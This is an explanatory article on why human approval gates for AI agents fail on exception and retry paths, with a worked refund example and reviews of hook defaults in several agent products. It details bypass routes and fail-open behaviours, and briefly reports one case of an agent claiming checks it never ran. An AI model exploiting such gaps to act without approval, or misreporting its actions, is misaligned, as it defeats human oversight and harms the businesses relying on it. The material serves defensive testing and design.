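# Why human approval gates for AI agents fail on exception and retry paths, and how to test them

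## How an approval gate works and where its error paths lie

An approval gate is the part of an AI agent's software that holds a risky action until a person has approved or refused it. Companies put gates in front of payments, deletions, outgoing e-mail and changes to live systems, where a mistake costs money or is hard to undo. When every component works, the agent asks for approval, a person answers, and the action goes ahead only if the person approved it. But the approval service may crash, the approver may be away, the network may drop the answer, or the machine may restart halfway through. Error-handling code then determines what happens to the action, and studies of production systems trace a large share of serious failures to this kind of code.

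An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools in a loop, choosing each step from the results so far. The model only produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments. An ordinary program around the model, the scaffold (many vendors call it a harness), reads the request and carries it out. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, this program keeps the state of the conversation, offers tools to the model, executes approved actions, returns the results, and either prompts the model again or stops. Developers usually build the approval gate into the scaffold because tool calls already pass through it.

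### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online retailer's support agent that a furniture order arrived broken. The agent reads the order history and proposes a $4,000 refund. Company policy requires a manager to approve refunds of that size. The target of the action is the separate payment service that moves the money. The effect is whatever change actually happens there, even if the scaffold's records differ.

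The model emits a tool call, such as `issue_refund(order=8812, amount=4000)`. The scaffold checks the call against its policy, finds that a manager must decide, and holds the call. It shows the manager the request, with the amount, the customer and the agent's reason. The manager clicks "approve". The approval service stores an approval record showing who approved which exact action, when, and under which policy, and sends the decision back to the scaffold. The scaffold then sends the call to the payment service, receives a confirmation, stores the result and passes it to the model, which writes to the customer.

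Published frameworks follow much the same sequence. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also uses a support agent, one that cancels orders. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending items with a resumable state. The application approves or rejects the items, and the same run continues from that state. The expense workflow in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is even closer to the refund. It validates an expense, reports that it is waiting, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the expense.

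Engineers often draw such a process as a state machine, a fixed set of states with the permitted moves between them:

```
proposed -> held -> shown -> decided -> returned -> dispatched -> recorded


|


+-----> refused (the call ends)
```

| State of the refund | Normal next step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The scaffold intercepts the call | The check crashes, or the call takes a route that has no check |
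| Held | The scaffold stores the request and notifies the manager | The process stops before it has stored the request |
| Shown | The manager reads the request and decides | The notice never arrives, the screen shows the wrong details, or nobody answers |
| Decided | The approval service stores the record | The manager clicks, but the write to the database fails |
| Returned | The scaffold reads the answer | The network loses the answer or delivers it late; the scaffold takes an empty reply for a yes; the model takes a refusal for a glitch and asks again |
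| Dispatched | The payment service pays and confirms | The service pays, the confirmation never arrives, and a second attempt pays again |
| Recorded | The model receives the result | The scaffold crashes after the payment and before it has stored the result |

Exactly one arrow leads into "dispatched", and it starts from a returned approval. The happy path is the sequence of steps when nothing goes wrong, and it follows the arrows. An error path is any sequence of steps after an exception, a timeout, a crash or a lost message. It is dangerous because it can add an arrow that isn't in the diagram, such as one from "held" straight to "dispatched".

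Some problems occur without a crash. In Cloudflare's sample code, the entry shown to the reviewer has a placeholder amount of zero, and a comment says the real figure would come from elsewhere. A team that copied the sample unchanged would show its manager a heading of "$0" above a line of text with the true sum. OpenAI's sample prints a notice that a cancellation needs approval, then approves it in the next line of code, where a real application would ask somebody. Both are teaching examples and shouldn't be held to production standards, but they show how little an approval record can prove. Agno, another agent framework, warns in its documentation that a record doesn't prove that the tool ran or that a real person made the decision.

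The order of the steps matters too. Cloudflare's audit example records the decision before releasing the waiting workflow. A crash between the two steps leaves a recorded approval and no payment, which an accountant can find and repair. If the steps were reversed, a crash could leave a payment with no record of who approved it.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability research distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that programmers use more or less interchangeably, and the distinction helps when analyzing approval gates. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It is dormant until it produces an error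 and active when it does.

Suppose the refund gate's developer forgot to handle an empty reply from the approval service. That omission is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months while the service replies normally. Then the service is overloaded and returns nothing. The scaffold marks the refund as cleared although no manager has seen it, and that wrong entry is the error. The gate fails if the payment service sends out $4,000 before somebody catches the entry. Failures also chain together. In this case the approval service failed first, and its failure reached the gate as an external fault.

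According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive. Rare combinations of internal state and outside requests activate them, and these combinations are hard to reproduce. An empty reply that arrives while a large refund is pending is one such combination, and a test suite that simulates only a working approval service will not produce it.

When an operation cannot finish normally, programs in most languages raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the usual sequence. The code that runs in response is called an exception handler. A timeout is a limit on how long the program waits for a reply. If a refund request times out, the payment service may have refused the refund, crashed, or already paid it. After a timeout, the handler often retries, meaning it sends the same request again. This works well for fetching a web page, but retrying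 a refund can pay the customer twice.

A system is in a degraded mode when some of its functions have failed but it still offers the rest. For example, a support agent whose approval service is down might keep answering questions and drafting refunds but not send any refunds. When a gate cannot complete its check, it fails open if it lets the action proceed and fails closed if it blocks the action.

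A gate can fail open by accident because of one missing line of code. In Cloudflare's basic expense sample, the workflow waits for approval, logs the approver's name and processes the expense without checking whether an approval came back. Cloudflare's later sample on timeouts adds that check and treats an empty value as an expired wait. If an expired wait does return an empty value, as the later sample assumes, the basic sample would process the expense after seven days without a response.

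For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. That also suits the refund, since delaying $4,000 for a day does less harm than sending it to the wrong person, although the customer with the broken furniture waits longer. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Failing closed does not always meet that definition. For example, an agent that needs approval to shut down an overheating machine might do more damage by waiting.

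### Every route to the action

The manager's approval protects the company only if no large refund can reach the payment service by another route. An approval gate must therefore cover every route to the action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

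Recovery and remembered checks are both concerns in agent frameworks. Recovery occurs when a restarted agent resumes a half-finished refund. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a form of remembered check, off by default, that lets a reviewer answer "trust" to skip the prompt for later calls to the same tool in that session. A manager who answered "trust" for a $40 refund would also clear a $4,000 refund later in the session, because the approval isn't tied to an exact action.

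Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that such holes last because normal use does not exercise improper access paths, so nobody notices them. If a mechanism permits only what someone has explicitly allowed, a mistake in it tends to block something and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that forbids only what someone has listed tends to let something through unnoticed. Current frameworks differ on this point. The review component of LangChain, an open-source agent framework, pauses only the tools that a developer has listed, while the one from Strands Agents requires approval for every tool that a developer has not exempted. If the retailer later adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to update the gate, the LangChain agent will issue credit without review, but the Strands agent will need approval.

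An approval check can also be in the wrong place. Anthropic publishes a development kit for agents built on its Claude models, in which each tool call goes through up to six steps: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback function where the developer can ask a person. A call that an earlier step approves never reaches the callback. Suppose the manager's prompt is in the callback, and a colleague adds the refund tool to the allow rules to avoid prompts for small refunds. The $4,000 refund then goes out without the manager being asked. The TypeScript version of the kit prints a warning for the simplest configurations of this kind, but it doesn't detect allow rules that come from settings files. Anthropic recommends moving the check into a hook, which runs even for calls that the allow rules would approve.

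Other routes bypass the tool altogether. In Anthropic's kit, a rule against writing to a folder stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still open the files itself. Similarly, a refund agent could bypass its tool if it had command-line access to a machine that stores the payment service's password. OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. This is a reason for the retailer to keep the payment credentials inside the one piece of code that checks for a valid approval, so that first attempts, retries and resumed runs all have to pass through it. By the standard of AI control, a branch of AI safety research, such a gate should hold even if the model is not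 trying to cooperate.

### Blocking prompts, hooks and saved pauses

Some features that vendors describe as "human in the loop" are not gates. *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop* (Rao, 2026) compares six frameworks and finds that the phrase covers very different mechanisms. In AutoGen, the person joins the conversation as another participant. Rao's example relies on an instruction to the model to ask before it touches files, and no code holds the call. A review feature in CrewAI collects feedback only after the agent has finished its task and all its tool calls have run, by which time the $4,000 would be gone.

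The simplest design that does hold a call is a blocking prompt, which stops the program until someone answers. Strands Agents has a terminal version that prints the tool's name and input and waits for "y" or "n". Developers can replace the terminal with a Slack message or a web page. Anthropic's callback works the same way and can wait indefinitely. In its sample code, any reply other than "y" counts as a refusal, so a typo blocks the action. But a blocking prompt depends on a running process. If the manager is away until Monday and the server restarts on Saturday, the question is lost.

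A hook is a check that the scaffold runs before each tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can be a small program that receives the tool's name and arguments and returns "deny", "ask", "allow" or "defer", which lets the process exit and resume later. If several hooks disagree, Claude Code applies the most restrictive result. A hook for the retailer could allow refunds under $100 and send the rest to a manager, which spares people from prompts they would soon stop reading. A hook runs only on calls that match its pattern, so one set on the file-editing tools misses changes the agent makes to a file through a shell command. If a hook works by contacting a web address and the request fails, Claude Code by default reports an error and lets the action continue, so a refund with no other check would be issued. Developers can set such a hook to block the action on failure instead.

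When a decision may take days, developers save the run's state and let the process end. LangChain does this with a checkpointer, which writes the agent's state to storage, and Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running. Rao rates only the option built on LangGraph, the library underneath LangChain's component, as fully resumable after a restart. Rao rates OpenAI's option "partial" because the application has to store the saved state itself. Rao also finds that Agno loses the run after a restart, but this applies to its reviews of workflow steps. Agno also documents approvals stored in a database, where a client can look one up, resolve it and continue the run.

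Resuming a saved run reruns some of its code. In LangChain's newer mode, which pauses once per tool call, any component listed before the review runs again up to the pause, and LangChain warns developers that the repeated code must have no side effects. In a Cloudflare mode where the model writes a whole program instead of single calls, the program restarts from the top after an approval, and the calls it had already completed replay from a log until it reaches the approved one. If a manager approves the refund on Friday, the software may therefore reconstruct the call on Monday before sending it.

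## What studies of production failures say about error handling

The main evidence that error-handling code causes the worst software failures comes from databases and file systems and predates AI agents. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues traced 198 failures in five widely used systems from the original fault to what users saw. The systems were three databases (Cassandra, HBase and Redis), the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which spreads files across many machines, and Hadoop MapReduce, which runs large computations on them. Developers designed all five to survive the loss of individual machines and tested them heavily.

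### Where the catastrophic failures came from

Yuan and colleagues sampled failures from the projects' public issue trackers. They kept severe failures from 2010 onwards that developers had confirmed, and dropped reports where the same person had reported the problem and taken on the repair, since these probably came from internal testing. They then picked about 40 failures per system at random. Two people investigated each failure separately, using the tracker discussion, logs, source code and repair, before agreeing on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures and published its diagnoses online as *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*.

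The team counted 48 of the 198 failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 44 of these (92%), the software detected a problem it could have survived, such as a broken disk, a bad setting or a bug, and signalled an error. The failure became catastrophic because the code that responded to the error was wrong. Faulty error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

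The developers had usually seen the error coming. In all but one case their code checked for it and then did the wrong thing.

| Mistake in the handler | Share of catastrophic failures | What it would have taken to find it |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% | Reading the handler |
| It caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% | Reading the handler |
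| It was unfinished, with a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% | Reading the handler |
| It was wrong in a way specific to that system, and failed whenever it ran | 23% | Running the handler once in a test |
| It failed only in a situation the developers had not foreseen | 34% | Knowing the system well and imagining the situation |

In one failure, HBase lost data because its code ignored an error. HBase stores a large table in regions and splits a region once it grows past a limit. An unreliable file system caused an exception partway through a split, after HBase had removed the old region from its index but before it had created the new ones. The handler caught any exception from the split and only logged "split failed", so the program carried on and the data in that region was lost. The developers fixed this by retrying the split inside the handler.

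In HDFS, the problem was a handler that caught too many kinds of error. Each storage machine registers with a central server, and the developers wanted a machine to shut itself down if it was running the wrong version of the software. But their handler caught `Throwable`, the broadest class of error in Java, rather than just the version error. When a glitch in the central server raised an unrelated error, all the storage machines shut down, which brought down the cluster. The developers fixed this by handling that particular error with a retry, but they kept the broad catch, so another unexpected error could still bring the cluster down.

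An unfinished handler in MapReduce left jobs hanging after a rare restart, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes. In another HBase failure, a machine died while HBase was reassigning a region. This raised a rare error, and its handler shut down the whole cluster. Any test that triggered the error would have exposed the mistake. In one of the complex cases, however, a client computer with faulty memory misread almost every block of data and reported each one as corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking them and marked the blocks as permanently damaged for everybody. The handler made sense for ordinary corruption, so a test of that would have passed.

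### Reproducing the failures

These failures happened on large clusters, sometimes after months of operation, but most were easy to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test (a small automated test of one part of a program) could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures. They found that 74% were deterministic, meaning the same sequence of events always caused the failure. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and two were enough for 84%. No failure depended on the contents of a user's data.

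The order of events mattered much more. About three quarters of the failures needed more than one event, such as a write followed by a restart, and in 88% of those the events had to happen in a specific order. But 90% of all failures needed no more than three events. Starting a service was one of the necessary events in 58% of failures, and an unreachable machine was one in 24%. These events closely resemble an agent restarting during an approval or failing to reach the approval service.

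Developers had already tested these systems with random error injection and automatic bug finders. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the large number of possible event sequences. A test that starts the system normally and then injects errors will seldom reach the state in which an error handler fails, so they recommend starting from the handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

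### A checker for bad handlers

The mistakes in the first three rows of the table are simple enough for a program to find. Yuan and colleagues wrote one for Java, called Aspirator. It finds the handler for each instruction that can raise an exception, and warns if the handler is empty or only writes to a log, contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment, or catches a broad class of errors and shuts the program down. Using Aspirator and fixing what it found would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the study's four Java systems.

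The team ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. It took less than 15 seconds per system on a laptop and found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, along with 115 false alarms. A "bad practice" is a suspicious handler whose consequences the team could not determine without knowing the system better. The team reported 171 findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. The developers of most of the nine systems were already using another automatic bug finder.

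Some exception handlers contained only a comment. One in CloudStack read "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Another, in HBase, read "Will never happen", but the exception was possible. The HBase code created a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus one. If the timestamp was already the largest number its format could store, adding one made it wrap around to a negative number, and the code raised an exception because the range ended before it started. Ignoring that exception could have lost data.

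Some developers welcomed the reports, but one replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Yuan and colleagues attributed part of the problem to deadlines, which lead developers to prioritise new features over error handling. They ran Aspirator on its own source code and found five empty handlers.

### How far to trust the 92%

The figure rests on 48 catastrophic failures, 21 of them from HBase. Yuan and colleagues give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for the whole sample of 198 failures. The uncertainty is larger for the catastrophic failures alone, with a standard 95% interval of about 80% to 97% for 44 out of 48. The sample also comes from issue trackers that mainly record software bugs. Users report configuration mistakes more often in discussion forums, so the team drew no conclusions about how common each type of original fault is.

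The definition of a catastrophe probably raises the figure too. These systems have backup machines and automatic recovery, so when a single broken component takes down the whole service, something in the recovery has usually gone wrong, and recovery code is largely error-handling code. Yuan and colleagues also point out that they could not see the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly. The 92% therefore describes catastrophes that had already happened and doesn't measure the chance that a bad handler will cause one.

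They raise a further objection to their own result. In a large system, handlers can call functions that call other functions, so most of the code may be reachable from some handler. Almost any bug would then count as "incorrect error handling". They reply that many of the bugs were visible in the handler itself, and that there aren't many handlers to read (HDFS has 2,652). This answers the objection for the 35% of catastrophes caused by trivial mistakes, and fairly well for the 23% that running the handler once would have exposed. It is weaker for the complex 34%, where finding the bug requires understanding the rest of the system. The safest claim is that simple checks of handlers would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

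Other evidence points the same way, though the figures are lower. Yuan and colleagues cite a study of IBM's MVS operating system in the late 1980s, in which incorrect error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of those with high impact. They also looked at public accounts of cloud outages. Facebook blamed the severity of a two-and-a-half-hour outage on "an unfortunate handling of an error condition". In Amazon's 2011 outage, a configuration change sent heavy traffic to a backup network that could not carry it. Storage machines then kept searching for free space without waiting long enough between attempts, which added more traffic. The team acknowledges that these accounts are anecdotal, and companies choose which outages to explain in public.

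### Bugs in agent software

Several 2026 studies of bugs in agent software appear to contradict the older findings. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu et al., 2026) collected 5,669 bug reports from five agent frameworks and compared a sample of 1,000 with earlier results for deep-learning software. It attributed only one report in the sample (0.10%) to incorrect exception handling, compared with 5.5% in deep-learning frameworks. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon et al., 2026) sorted 1,268 bugs in agents into eleven types, none of them for error handling.

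Much of the difference comes from how the studies label bugs. Zhu and colleagues assigned each report one main cause and put a further 6.6% under problems with outside modules, which include timeouts and errors from outside services. A bug in how a framework handles a timeout would probably be counted there. Islam and colleagues count a missing safety check as a logic bug. These studies also cover bugs of every severity, whereas the 92% applies only to catastrophic failures.

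Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, report results closer to those of the older studies. They examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, and the most common specific cause, at 12.5%, was a case that the code did not handle. That category is broader than error handling because it also includes missing features, such as support for another scripting language. In 14 of the bugs, the framework silently ignored a user's setting. If that setting required approval for refunds, the agent could issue them without approval, and nobody would see an error.

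*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run code. About 38% affected tool calling and another 25% affected command execution, which is where approval gates sit.

The studies' findings differ on how visible such bugs are. Zhu and colleagues classed 76% of their sample as incorrect behaviour and only 5.5% as crashes, while Zhang, Zhang and Tan classed 54% of theirs as crashes and errors. The second study counted any exception the framework raised, even if the program kept running, and included only fixed bugs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs that appear only when the model produces a particular kind of output and the scaffold handles it badly. The largest group, 108 bugs, produced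 no warning. In one of these, Codex reported carrying out a series of browser checks, but the scaffold had no record of those tool calls.

Chen and colleagues also show that the effect of an error depends on which layer of the scaffold catches it. They looked at cases where the model called a real tool with an unexpected value. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such bugs ended in a crash because the framework passed the exception upwards. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became endless retries. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 produced a raw error message in place of the tool's result. Depending on the framework, a failed approval check could therefore stop the refund or give the model another attempt at it.

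Code that handles timeouts can still fail. In a Codex bug from the same study, a command ran past its time limit and the scaffold killed it. But the command had started a second process, which held the output channel open. The scaffold kept waiting for the output to end, so the agent hung.

Developers test agents' error recovery less thoroughly than their tool calls. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) sampled 700 decision points in ten popular agents where the scaffold's behaviour depends on the model's output. The projects' tests covered every possible outcome for 9 of 51 decisions about error recovery (18%), compared with 63 of 165 about tool calls (38%) and 15 of 30 that enforced a policy (50%). Coverage was lowest for decisions about coordinating the agent's work, at 14 of 98 (14%). The numbers are small, and the policy group comes from a separate classification,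 so it can overlap with the others. Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy checks are easy to test because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns yes or no, though such a test doesn't cover crashes.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan found a similar gap in bug fixes. Developers added a test to 44% of fixes overall, but to only 31% of fixes in the layer that runs the agent's main loop.

Approval controls are common. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In 123, they saw signs that an action checked in one mode might be reachable through another, such as when the agent runs without a user present. Of these projects, 114 had some form of approval or authorization. That figure overstates the number of real gates because it includes ordinary login checks, and the team recorded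 only whether a control existed. Tests for failures over several steps of tool use were rare.

### What carries over to approval gates

None of these studies counts the failures of approval gates, so any conclusion about gates is an inference. The case for drawing one is that a gate is built from the same parts as the systems Yuan and colleagues examined: a program asks another machine for something, the answer may not come, and a handler decides what to do next. In simplified Python, the retailer's gate might look like this:

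```python
decision = None
try:
    decision = approval_service.ask(call)
except Exception:
    pass
if decision != "refused":
    payment_service.refund(call)
```

The code sends the refund if the manager approves and withholds it if the manager refuses, so tests of both answers would pass. But if the approval service crashes, the handler ignores the error, `decision` stays empty, and the company pays the $4,000. This is the same mistake as the one in HBase. Changing the last condition to `decision == "approved"` fixes it, because then only an explicit approval releases the money.

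The findings about testing should carry over well to code like this. A unit test could replace the approval service with a stand-in that raises an error, then check that no refund went out. It would need no cluster or real payments, and no language model, because the test can supply the tool call itself. A test of the whole agent is harder to repeat. Chen and colleagues found that bugs involving the model's output are difficult to reproduce because the output varies from run to run. The figure of 74% for deterministic failures is therefore a poor guide to agents as a whole.

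Even a Python version of Aspirator would need different rules to flag the gate above. To avoid false alarms, Aspirator does not flag an empty handler if the code in the try block sets a variable and the next lines check it, as the gate does. A checker for gates would have to determine whether any path leads from a failed approval check to the payment service.

The standard for failure is also different in the older studies. Shutting down on an unexpected error counted as a catastrophe for HDFS because people could no longer reach their files, but failing closed is usually the better outcome for a refund gate. Repairs don't always transfer either. A retry fixed the HBase handler, but it would risk a double payment in a refund gate.

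The biggest difference is that people are less likely to notice a missing approval. Users complain when a database is down or their data disappears, and the system printed an explicit error message in 76% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. An unapproved refund looks like any other refund. The customer is pleased, the payment service confirms the transfer, and the agent records a success. Nobody has a reason to file a bug report, so studies based on bug reports will tend to miss such failures, and a low count in those studies doesn't show that they are rare. Zhang, Zhang and Tan acknowledge that their data leave out silent and unreported failures. To find the missing approval, the retailer would have to compare the payments that went out with its approval records.

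## When the approval check itself fails

The check in an approval gate is a program that can crash, fail to start, return unreadable output or lose its connection. The scaffold then holds a $4,000 refund with no decision about it. (A manager who never answers is a separate problem, because the check is still working.) The scaffold can run the check again, which is usually safe because a check moves no money, though the manager may get a second notice. It could also hand the refund to another control, such as a prompt on a supervisor's screen, or stop the whole run. If those options run out, it must either send the refund or block it.

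A single line in an exception handler can settle that choice:

```python
def may_proceed(call):
    try:
        answer = approval_service.ask(call)
    except Exception as error:
        log(error)
        return True      # fail-open; "return False" fails closed
    return answer == "approved"
```

The scaffold sends the refund only if this function returns `True`. The last line returns `True` only for an explicit approval, but if the approval service is down, the handler also returns `True` and the scaffold sends the refund. Changing `True` to `False` in the handler makes the gate fail closed.

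In many coding agents, the approval check is a hook that runs as a separate program. The developer then has to choose a default for failed checks in both the hook and the scaffold. The hook's error handler covers errors caught while the hook is running, such as a lost connection. If the hook never starts, the scaffold's rule applies.

### What Claude Code does

Claude Code continues with a tool call when the hook that checks it fails. These details come from Anthropic's *Hooks reference* as of 22 November 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.314. A hook returns its result through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and through any text it prints, usually in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Exit code 2 blocks the tool call, 0 means success, and any other code is treated as an error but doesn't block the call. Developers can easily use 1 by mistake when they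 mean to block a call, because it is the usual failure code on Unix systems. A Python script that crashes also returns 1, so a hook written in Python doesn't block the call if it crashes.

| What happens to the hook | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| It exits with code 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| It exits with code 0 and prints nothing | Continues | Continues |
| It exits with code 1 and prints nothing | Continues | Blocks |
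| It exits with code 1 but prints a valid decision | Follows the decision | Blocks |
| It exits with code 0 but prints invalid JSON | Continues | Blocks |
| Its script is missing | Continues | Blocks |
| It runs out of time | Continues | Blocks |
| It calls a web service that is unreachable or returns an error | Continues | Blocks |

"Continues" means the call moves on to Claude Code's other permission rules. A developer at the keyboard may still see a prompt, but if an allow rule covers the tool, the call runs without one. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent starts with all tool permissions granted and shows no permission dialogs, according to GitHub's *hooks reference*.

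When a web-based hook fails, the action continues, because Claude Code blocks it only if the approval service sends a successful response (a status code in the 200s) with the refusal in the JSON body. A failed connection delivers no such response. After a timeout, ten minutes by default, Claude Code cancels the hook and discards its output. An approval service that refused the refund with status 403, the standard web code for "forbidden", would also fail to stop it.

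This default probably exists because hooks also run code formatters, loggers and notifications, and few developers want their agent to halt because a formatter crashed. As of version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run a command or call a web address. The option has no effect on hooks that run in the background. It also has no effect on hooks that decide whether the agent may finish its work, because blocking there sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic notes that the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. If a hook calls a tool on a connected server, a lost connection lets the action continue.

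The default also depends on the computer. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands, some failed hooks block the call even if the developer has not set `onFailure`. Installing Git for Windows later, even for an unrelated reason, makes the same hooks fail open, so a team could lose protection that worked when they tested it.

Anthropic's development kit has another rule for hooks that run as functions inside the developer's own application. If the function exceeds its time limit before a tool call, the kit blocks the call, but if the function raises an exception, the call continues to the other permission rules. A refund gate built this way would block the refund if the approval service were too slow but might allow it if the service crashed. For a hook that must approve a change of model, Anthropic says that "a hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the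 switch". The same reasoning applies to a hook that crashes before a refund. The kit has a setting that makes exceptions block the call too.

### What other products do

As of September 2026, Cursor's *Hooks* gives the same default for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. If a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, the action goes through unless the developer has set `failClosed` to true. Cursor recommends that setting for security-critical hooks on calls to outside tools. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* warns that one stray line of text before the JSON makes a hook's output unreadable to Google's command-line agent, which then defaults to "Allow". According to Google's *Hooks reference*, exit code 2 blocks the action and any other error code produces a warning.

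OpenAI's Codex fails open in some cases and closed in others. As OpenAI's *Hooks* described it in May 2026, if a hook that runs before a tool call returns an unsupported field, Codex marks the hook as failed but continues the tool call. If a hook that answers Codex's own approval requests returns certain reserved fields, it fails closed. OpenAI calls the first type of hook a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

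The most important of these unsupported replies for human approval is "ask", which means that a person should decide. When a Codex hook returned "ask", Codex would report an error and continue the call. Codex's ordinary approval rules might still stop the call, but the hook's "ask" had no effect. Cursor also accepts "ask" from its general pre-tool hook without enforcing it. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution returns permission*, Cursor's staff confirmed the same defect for all shell commands and advised developers to use "deny". In these cases the check worked but the scaffold didn't act on its result, so a fail-closed setting for crashes might not have helped.

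### Should a broken check block the action?

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, deliberately built a gate that fails open. If one of its checks raises an exception, the software records the error and allows the call, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate actions. They tested the gate on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in which the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. The gate's four small programs read the booking database before each change and reject calls that break a rule. With the checks in place, a small model, gpt-4o-mini, completed 42.0% of its attempts correctly, up from 29.6%.

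False blocks were a reasonable worry, because one of the four checks was right in only 5% of its rejections, even without a crash. Failing open also limits the harm a new check can do, since the agent behaves roughly as it did before anyone added the check if the check crashes.

A retailer, by contrast, might let an agent issue $4,000 refunds only because a manager must approve them. If the gate fails open, the agent can issue those refunds without approval, which the retailer would never have allowed. The airline benchmark scores the final state of the database, so wrongly blocking a booking change and making a forbidden one can each cause one task to fail. For the retailer, though, a wrong refund costs far more than a late one.

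A short calculation makes the difference clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the manager would have refused the action, *L* the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of delaying a good one. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

If a wrong refund loses $4,000 and a day's delay costs $20 in staff time and goodwill, the threshold is about 0.5%, so the retailer should fail closed if the manager would refuse more than one refund in 200. If the two costs are equal, as they roughly are in the benchmark, the threshold is 50%, and failing open makes sense as long as most calls are legitimate.

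*p* should be the probability for actions that arrive while the check is broken, which may be much higher than the average. In the Cursor bug report *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's script copied the blocked command into its refusal message, and some commands made that message invalid JSON. Cursor couldn't read the refusal and ran the command. The script's approvals used fixed text and always arrived intact, so the fault could affect only refusals. The fix was to build the message with a tool that formats JSON correctly. Cursor's staff agreed that for security-focused hooks, "fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

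A team can choose different defaults for different actions by the same agent. Failing open is defensible for checks that only log, format or advise, for actions that are easy to undo, and where the target system enforces the rule itself. Reddy and colleagues found that their kind of check added little in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. Emergency actions, such as shutting down an overheating machine, may also justify failing open. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should fail closed if only the gate can stop them.

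When an approval check fails closed, a fault in the scaffold can block every user's actions at once. Users' hooks in Cursor had returned `null` to mean "no objection", but in May 2026 Cursor began to treat that reply as invalid and block the action. The user who filed *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* rated the product "unusable". Staff confirmed the bug and told users to return an empty object until it was fixed. A team whose check fails closed needs a quick way to repair it, or people will be tempted to switch it off.

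### Two ways Cursor lost refusals

In the first of two defects that Cursor's staff confirmed, the hook worked correctly, but Cursor could treat it as finished before reading everything it had printed. This could happen when a hook exited quickly, because a program's output can arrive after the program exits. If the missing text was a refusal, the command ran. The user who reported this in *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* found it in version 3.11.19, from July 2026, and traced it as far back as version 2.0.4. Cursor had confirmed and closed a similar report in March.

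The proper fix is for Cursor to finish reading a hook's output before it acts on the hook's exit. As a stopgap, staff suggested that hooks wait about 50 milliseconds before exiting, but said this wasn't guaranteed to work. They also told users not to rely on hooks alone to block risky commands, and to use Cursor's built-in controls over which commands run automatically.

A fail-closed setting would probably catch only some of these lost answers. A truncated JSON message is invalid, so Cursor could recognize it as a failure. But an empty reply with a success code looks the same as a reply from a hook that has no objection. Claude Code also accepts an empty reply as a success, even with `onFailure` set to block. For a refund, the code that holds the payment credentials should require a stored approval before it pays, so that the refund stays pending if the answer is lost.

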